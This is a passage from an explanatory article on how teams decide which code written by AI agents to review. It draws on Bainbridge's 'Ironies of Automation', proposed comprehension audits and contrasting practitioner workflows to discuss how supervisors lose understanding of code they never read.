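3. If a failure could do serious harm and the team can't undo it quickly or can't test for it properly, have someone who would recognise the fault read the code that could cause it.

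The deciding factor is whether the team can undo the harm, which is often much harder than restoring the old code. The table applies the rule to three changes. In the migration, an agent moves customers' addresses to a new database table and deletes the old column.

| | Button colour | Password-reset link | Database migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of failure | An ugly or unreadable button | Stolen accounts, or users locked out | Lost or scrambled addresses |
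| Undoing the harm | Takes minutes | A stolen account stays stolen | Restoring a backup may lose recent orders |
| Testing the behaviour | A screenshot is enough | Easy for expiry, hard for simultaneous requests and unknown attacks | A trial on a copy helps, but live data may have changed |
| What to read | Nothing | The code that creates and redeems links | All of it, with a second reader |

Skipping code review for the button is safe only if the change affects nothing else. An agent might alter a colour that 40 other pages use, or edit an unrelated file. Grebenyuk, who lets agents fix small visible bugs without reading the code, therefore looks at screenshots and also has a script check the diff. The script can raise the agent's risk rating but never lower it. A change to shared code, existing tests or more than a handful of files is rated at least medium risk, so he reviews it.

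A programmer can read the reset link's two risky parts in a few minutes. She might catch the double-use bug or the six-digit secret code. She might also notice a fault that the plan caused. The new `sent_at` column is empty for links emailed before the change. Because `redeem()` subtracts `sent_at` from the current time, the page would crash for anyone who clicked one of those links. The tests wouldn't reveal this because they create only new links.

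The migration needs the most reading, but the team can make it less dangerous. The agent could copy the addresses to the new table, keep both copies up to date for a month, and delete the old column in a separate change. If the copy was wrong, the team could return to the old column without losing anything. Someone should still read the copying code, and the deletion needs close attention because it is hard to undo. Feature flags make changes to ordinary code similarly easy to reverse, which is partly why the Claude Code team can leave so much unread.

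A team can also keep agents out of the riskiest areas unless a person decides otherwise. The sample instructions in Osmani's article prohibit changes to authentication, billing, migrations and the checks in existing tests. Under these instructions, both the reset link and the migration would need an explicit exception.

The rule applies to one change at a time, so it can't prevent the code from gradually getting worse. Each duplicated function does little harm by itself, and the rule would allow hundreds of them.

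### Supervising code that nobody reads

When people stop reading most of the code, they gradually stop understanding it. Osmani once merged an agent's feature for marking favourites into his own project after the tests passed and it seemed to work in the browser. A few days later he wanted to adjust what happens when a user taps the icon, but he couldn't explain how the feature worked. He had to work through it step by step before he could guide the agent.

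*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) connects this problem to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, where automation took over the routine work and left people to supervise it and step in when it failed. Stepping in takes more skill than the routine work did, but supervisors lose their skills because they no longer practise that work. They also lose track of what the system is doing, which they need to know when something goes wrong.

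A programmer who approves specs for a year is in much the same position. She may not have to read `redeem()` until someone is using it to steal accounts, and then she has to read it quickly. HumanLayer's engineers faced a similar task when their agents couldn't fix an outage.

Some experimental evidence suggests that relying on AI weakens the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers who were learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and it didn't make them significantly faster on average. The result may not apply to experts who already know their codebase. It is more worrying for junior developers, who may never acquire the knowledge that supervision requires.

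Conor Bronsdon (2026) takes the opposite view in *My Robot Army*, telling readers to stop reading code unless they work on truly critical systems, because reading it slows down both them and their agents. In his own workflow, one agent writes a change and runs the tests, models from other companies review it, and a lead agent checks their findings and decides whether the change is ready. Questions that need human judgement go to him. Bronsdon discloses that he has consulted for a company whose service he uses in this workflow, and an AI-memory product sponsors his newsletter.

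He is right about most changes. Reading the diff for a button colour protects almost nobody, and a person who insists on reading everything will soon skim. But his exception for critical infrastructure is too narrow, because a mistake in the password-reset page of an ordinary shop's website can also do customers irreversible harm. His workflow also sends the hardest questions to the person who has stopped reading the code, which is the arrangement Bainbridge warned about. That person needs to know the system well enough to answer them. Grebenyuk also leaves much of his code unread, but he thinks people still have to understand the architecture, its limits and its critical parts.

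The Claude Code team accepts some loss of understanding. According to InfoQ, the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That was already true of most large programs, but somebody usually knew each part. Team members now ask Claude instead of looking for the author of a change. This works well for everyday questions, and an agent can search a codebase far faster than a colleague can remember it. It helps least when Claude has misunderstood the code, since someone who has never read it may not notice a wrong answer.

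Teams may be able to leave routine changes unread without losing much knowledge. Adams and colleagues examined how review spreads knowledge at Meta and found the trade-off favourable so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They expect this could change as RADAR handles more.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift. A programmer could spend an hour a day reading a few merged changes, chosen at random from those nobody had to read. That would reduce her capacity in the last row of the illustrative table from 150 changes a day to 125. She would keep in practice and see the duplicated code and overgrown functions that the rule lets through.

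Reading doesn't guarantee understanding, so Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they must stop developing it until they can. The proposal is for companies that build the most advanced AI models, and it would be too burdensome for most teams. But the researchers expect people to read more carefully if they know an audit is possible. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions were more likely to check information from an automated system.

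A small team could pick one merged change a week and ask whoever approved it to explain it to a colleague. If the change was the reset link, that person should be able to say where the site checks whether a link has been used, and what happens if two requests arrive at the same time. If nobody on the team can answer, someone should read the code that week rather than wait for the page to fail.
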